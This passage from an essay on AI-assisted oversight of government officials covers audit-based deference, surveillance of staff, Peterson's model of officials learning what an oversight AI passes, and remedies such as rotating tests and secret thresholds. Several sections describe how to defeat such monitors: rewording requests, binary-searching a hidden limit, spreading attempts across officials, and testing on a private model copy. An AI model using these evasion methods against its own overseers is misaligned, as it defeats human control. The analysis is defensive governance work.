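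A "material-model-change trigger" would require a new procedure when an update effectively changed the rule the system applied. Suppose a tax agency replaces the model that selects charities for audit. The written criteria stay the same, but the new model gives much more weight to political campaigning as a sign of tax fraud, which affects the charities much as a new rule would.

It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system are material enough to require review. An agency might run the old and new versions on 10,000 past cases and require review if more than 1 per cent of the results differ. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 results change, or 0.6 per cent, so the update passes without review. If 45 of those changes affect the 500 charities in the sample that criticise the government, 9 per cent of that group get a different result. The agency would therefore need to compare results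 for politically sensitive groups as well as overall, and someone outside the agency should choose the groups. The same test should apply to the oversight AI, because an update that stopped it from flagging one kind of misuse might barely change its total number of flags.

Caputo would then have courts practise "deference to audit". Judges would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would reward agencies for testing their AI, and one evaluation can cover thousands of decisions. Judges can also check whether an agency carried out a proper audit more easily than they can examine a model.

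If a court deferred to an agency because its tax AI had done well in an audit, it would be using evidence about the software to settle a question about an official's motive. Courts should therefore defer only on what the audit tested, and they would need to know who chose and paid the auditor. Even then, victims who never learn of a search can't challenge it in court.

Caputo himself complains that procedures have piled up. In one of his examples, the government took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change a single number in an air-quality standard. Dossiers, triggers and audits would add paperwork at first. He expects the total burden to fall because agencies can reuse evaluations, but frequent model updates would reduce that saving.

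### Turning the monitor on the staff

An AI system that checks officials' requests for misuse could also check their messages for disloyalty. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Trump appointees had told Environmental Protection Agency managers that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was using AI to look for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The appointees said the monitoring covered software including Microsoft Teams, which staff use for calls and chats, and that DOGE was looking for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission.

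Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using the AI. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its questions. After publication, the EPA said it was "looking at AI to better optimize agency functions" but was not using it in making personnel decisions with DOGE. The agency did not directly say whether it was using AI to monitor its staff.

EPIC (2025) opened an investigation and cited similar reports about the Department of Veterans Affairs. American Oversight (2025), a watchdog group, requested records about AI from the EPA, DOGE and the General Services Administration. Neither announcement adds independent evidence that the monitoring took place, but a threat of monitoring can silence people even if the software doesn't exist. One manager reportedly warned colleagues to be careful about what they said, typed and did.

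An agency has legitimate reasons to monitor its own computers, for example to catch an employee who sells tax records. But much of the same technology can be used to check employees' loyalty. Someone could convert a misuse monitor to that purpose by giving it access to staff messages and replacing a few paragraphs of its instructions, and the agency might not have to buy new software.

Software that flags unusual behaviour could be especially dangerous to people who resist improper orders. If the South Korean army's commanders had run such a monitor in December 2024, it might have flagged Colonel Kim Moon-sang's repeated refusals but not the orders he was resisting. A monitor could similarly flag a tax employee who copied improper requests to show them to an inspector general.

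The first safeguard is to limit what the overseer can read. It needs the requests that officials make to a government AI and the records those requests open, but it does not need private chats, votes or opinions about the president. Staff should have a channel to an inspector general or Congress that the overseer can't read. The law could bar agencies from disciplining anyone over a flag until an outside reviewer confirms that the request was improper.

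Such limits would last only as long as someone independent could enforce them. The people who control the overseer should have to log their searches of its data, and a different body should audit those searches. If a political appointee asked the overseer for a list of employees who had criticised the president, that request should also trigger a flag, which should go to someone other than the appointee.

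## How officials can learn what passes review

Even an independently controlled oversight AI can lose much of its value if officials learn which requests it lets through. Suppose a tax official asks for the returns of twelve opposition donors, and the AI flags the request. He asks for eight, and the AI flags that too. He then asks for the same eight as part of a sample of forty business owners, citing an inquiry into cash payments, and the request passes. He now has most of the returns he wanted and knows how to word a request so that it passes.

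Peterson bases a theory of democratic decline on officials learning what passes review. An agency can use AI for official decisions only if someone can check the results against the law, so it turns the AI's uncertain judgements into fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records. These make open abuse easier to catch, but they also make the boundary between what passes and what the system flags, which he calls the "alignment surface", stable enough for insiders to study. Even if the government that built the system acted in good faith, a later government inherits it and can learn from the inside what passes.

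The danger is mostly in actions whose legality is unsettled. The system will probably flag a plainly unlawful order, but officials may be able to reword a contested one until it passes, leaving a record with no flags.

Peterson accepts that officials could always learn what passes review under written procedures. He thinks AI makes the problem worse because one review system can cover many kinds of work, and because a ruler can reword a request until software accepts it, without needing many officials to cooperate.

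### The chance that an attempt succeeds

In Peterson's model, *scale* is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review. *Standardisation* is how consistently the review treats similar requests across time, offices and subjects. Three safeguards work against a ruler who wants to exploit the system:

- limits on how many versions of a request he can submit
- separation of review from deployment, so that he can't easily turn the reviewers' feedback into a working plan
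- fast challenge and remedy, so that a harmful action doesn't last long enough to matter

Let *r* be the chance that one attempt passes review and is capable of serious harm, and *s* the chance that the action then lasts long enough to do it. An attempt succeeds with probability *rs* and fails with probability 1 − *rs*. If the ruler makes *M* attempts at each of *N* decision points, and the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *rs*)^(*MN*). The chance of at least one harmful action that passes and lasts is therefore

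1 − (1 − rs)^(MN)

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 1 in 100 and *s* is 1 in 10, so *rs* is 0.001. With 20 attempts at each of 50 decision points, the ruler has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If he gets only two attempts at each point, his chance falls to about 10 per cent. If he keeps his 20 attempts but faster courts halve *s*, his chance falls to about 39 per cent. If the system instead grows to 200 decision points, with 20 attempts at each and the original *s*, his chance rises to about 98 per cent.

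One success will seldom bring down a democracy, so Peterson also considers a ruler who needs several. If the ruler needs three, the chance of getting them is about 8 per cent with 50 decision points and 76 per cent with 200. This version best supports the paper's claim that the danger can rise sharply as AI spreads through government. In the simpler version, where one success is enough, each added decision point increases the risk slightly less than the one before, and the paper's "threshold" is just the level of risk that someone considers too high.

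### When more standardisation does harm

Peterson assumes that a democracy under an autocratic ruler fails if either open abuse or this quieter kind succeeds. Standardisation makes open abuse harder but quiet abuse easier. The first rounds of written rules and records deter the most blatant violations. Later rounds add less deterrence but continue to make it easier to learn what passes review. The table applies one of his formulas to invented figures.

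| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Half | 13% | 22% | 33% |
| Full | 3% | 39% | 41% |

The first half of the reform greatly reduces the total risk, and the second half increases it. In general, a little more standardisation does harm when

(1 − A) · k · x > D

Here *A* is the chance that open abuse succeeds, and *D* is the rate at which more standardisation reduces that chance. Scale is *x*, and *k*, which depends on the safeguards, measures how much standardised review helps the ruler. In the example, the turning point comes at just under 50 per cent standardisation. If the agency doubles the scale and keeps the same safeguards, the turning point falls to about 29 per cent. A reform that protects a small office could therefore be harmful across a whole government.

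The reversal happens because reforms often increase both auditability and predictability to insiders, which Peterson separates in an appendix. *Auditability* is how well overseers can trace and challenge what officials did. In the model, increasing auditability never raises the risk, while increasing predictability never lowers it. Fuller logs add auditability. An agency adds predictability when it sends fewer doubtful cases to human reviewers and lets software settle the rest by a fixed threshold, as a growing agency with too few reviewers tends to do.

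A dishonest user of the FBI's Query Assistant could keep rewording the justification for a search until the risk rating improves. The bureau could reduce this danger by saving every draft with its rating, so that an auditor could see how the user arrived at the final version.

A later democratic government may not fully repair a risky system. Peterson argues that pressure to cut costs or delays can push an agency into rapid expansion, and that large systems are harder to take apart. Once the pressure has passed, a government might sensibly keep the logs, separate some of the shared review routines, and stop when the next repair costs more than it seems to be worth, which can happen before the risk is back to an acceptable level.

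### Testing the assumptions

Peterson derives his results from a model's assumptions and has no field data on how often they occur, but researchers could test his predictions. He expects that after a change of government, agencies with broad AI review will produce more actions that follow procedure but provoke public challenge. The effect should be strongest where insiders get quick feedback, and weaker where the AI only advises. Researchers with access to an agency's logs could also look for series of similar requests that end as soon as one passes.

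The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. Suppose all 50 decision points use the same oversight AI and respond identically, so that a request either fails at all of them or succeeds at all of them. The ruler's chance of any success then falls from 63 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the average number of decision points he gets past stays at about one. Shared software therefore makes oversight failures rarer but much more damaging. Peterson emphasises the damage and cites research in which attacks on one AI model also worked on models from other developers.

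The formula also gives the twentieth attempt the same chance as the first, so it leaves out what an official learns along the way. Suppose a secret rule flags any request for more than a certain number of tax returns, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. An official who tries the middle of the remaining range each time can find the limit in ten attempts. With feedback this clear, the formula could badly underestimate the danger. The formula could also overestimate the danger, because it includes no penalty for a flagged attempt. An official who has to explain himself to an outside investigator after each flag may give up after the second.

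The boundary between what passes review and what doesn't may also shift, because agencies update their models and standardisation can settle some of the contested cases that a ruler would exploit. Peterson allows for this in another appendix. If standardisation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the share of contested cases that remain exploitable falls from 80 to 40 per cent, their product falls from 0.40 to 0.32, so quiet abuse becomes harder and the reversal disappears. Peterson doubts that procedures can settle constitutional disputes. That is plausible for a president's emergency powers, but less so for tax audits, where a clear rule about legislators' returns could remove much of the uncertainty.

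The strength of the courts is also fixed in the model. If a ruler first manages to pack the tribunal that hears challenges, his later actions will last longer and open abuse will become easier. Peterson acknowledges that this makes his basic model too optimistic. Even honest courts need time to gather evidence and hear both sides, so they can't reduce *s* to zero.

### Form over substance

The worry that auditing changes behaviour is much older than AI. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that audits impose their own values on organisations, often with unintended and harmful results. An organisation may put more effort into work that an auditor can verify than into work that matters. For instance, if an auditor checks only that every tax search has a written reason, staff will write reasons, but the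 searches may be no better.

Power (2021) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits, so that they go on producing accounts that auditors can check. He is less gloomy here than in his earlier work, adding that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even add value. His argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions, whereas Peterson is concerned with a ruler who deliberately uses the auditors' approval as cover.

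### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services provide unusually good evidence of how public bodies respond to a known pass mark. The government wanted them to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. From 2002, it published annual star ratings that depended heavily on this target, and the chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three of 32 services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05.

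Some of that improvement was false. The health inspectorate plotted the number of responses each service had recorded at each response time. Normally the numbers decline unevenly as the times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes. The inspectors used the responses recorded between seven and eight minutes to predict the number in the next minute. In most of the services with a significant break at eight minutes, the actual number was outside the expected range. The inspectors concluded that about a third of services had "corrected" their times.

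Bevan and Hamblin still think most of the improvement was real, because the corrections would have added at most 6 per cent to a service's performance, while total gains were as high as 20 per cent. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without publishing a ranking, and their services reached fewer than 60 per cent of such calls in time. A pass mark can therefore improve performance a lot even when some people cheat.

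Altering response times was open cheating and left a visible trace in the data. Other tactics were closer to the quiet abuse in Peterson's model because they broke no obvious rule. Staff alleged that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Every recorded time could then be accurate while rural patients waited longer. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

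Bevan and Hood point out that a manager who sees only that a service has met its target can't tell whether the service is good in every respect, has neglected whatever nobody measured, has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or has met it only because someone falsified the data. A pass from an oversight AI is ambiguous in the same way.

The practice could also continue under new leadership. Auditors found that control-room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. They did so up to three years after inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders, and after at least two changes of leadership.

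The comparison with a hostile government is limited because these staff were trying to please their superiors, not escape all control. A ruler would have more power over the reviewers but also face a more complicated test than a single number. The superiors' incentives are similar in both cases. Bevan and Hood note that nobody systematically audited the figures, and that a suspicious person might conclude the government preferred not to know. A ministry that wants to report a high compliance rate for its AI would have the same reason not to check the figure.

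### Making the boundary harder to learn

Bevan and Hood suggest disclosing a monitoring system's procedures and past results, but not exactly what it is currently checking. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are without knowing which are switched on or what speed triggers them.

A tax agency could publish a set of forty possible tests, pick ten at random each month, and reveal afterwards which ones it had used. An official who learned in March that a request for eight tax returns passes could not rely on that in April. But identical requests would get different results in different months. That would be unfair if a flag meant punishment, but it matters much less if a flag only means that a person reviews the request. The agency should also keep a few tests the same every month, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a rise in flags came from more misuse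 or from the change in tests.

Random human review has a similar advantage, because officials cannot avoid selection by changing their wording. It is likely to catch a trick that officials use repeatedly, but unlikely to catch one they need only once.

Limits on resubmission look very effective in the formula, but a ruler can get around them. If each official gets two attempts, the ruler can ask ten officials to submit one version each, unless the system also counts attempts by target. If the oversight AI runs on a model that anyone can buy, an aide could also test hundreds of wordings on a private copy without leaving a record in the government's log. The overseer's instructions should therefore stay outside the ministry's control, which would at least make these tests less accurate.

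Honest officials need second attempts too, since many improper searches at the FBI were typing errors. A human reviewer could correct these without counting them against anyone. The reviewer could also decide how much to say about why a search was flagged. For example, the reviewer could tell an official that the case number is wrong, which helps an honest official and reveals little, but withhold that the search would have passed with fewer than nine names, since that would show a dishonest official what to change.

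Bevan and Hood also recommend in-person visits, some at random. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors seldom leave without a useful tip from staff. An agency that has replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer people to offer such tips.

### Secret thresholds and the right to know the rules

The British doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths at each practice could have identified him in 1988, according to an analysis for the public inquiry. But Bevan and Hood argue that the monitoring would probably have failed if he had known the threshold. He seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he could have kept the number of deaths just below the threshold, while innocent doctors above it were investigated. Bevan and Hood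 relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

This is a strong argument for keeping an oversight AI's thresholds secret, and Flock gives a similar reason for not publishing its criteria for suspicious police searches. The objection is that people are entitled to know the rules that bind them. Officials can't knowingly comply with a limit they haven't seen, and citizens can't object that a threshold is too lax if they don't know what it is.

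An agency can often respect both concerns by publishing the rules but not the threshold for review. For example, a public law can allow staff to open a tax return only for a case assigned to them, while the agency keeps secret that a suspicion score above 0.8 triggers a review.

This solution works less well for contested actions. If no court has decided whether an action is lawful, and software blocks every request that scores above 0.8, the threshold is in practice a secret rule. Secrecy is therefore easier to defend when a flag leads only to human review. If the system can refuse a request, the official should get a reason and a way to appeal. Citizens who lose a benefit or face an investigation because of an action that passed review should also be able to challenge it, whatever its score.

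Secrecy also offers the least protection against the people who worry Peterson most. A minister may be able to appoint the person who sets the threshold, or demand to know it. Officials can learn it by using the system every day, while outside bodies with formal authority over the system may struggle to understand it. If the ministry knows the threshold, keeping it from the public wouldn't hinder a minister who wanted to abuse the system.

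It would be safer for a body outside the executive to set the thresholds and let legislators from more than one party inspect them in confidence. That body could publish old thresholds after a year, with an estimate from random audits of how many improper actions each one let through. A later government could study the published thresholds, so the body would have to replace them before releasing them.
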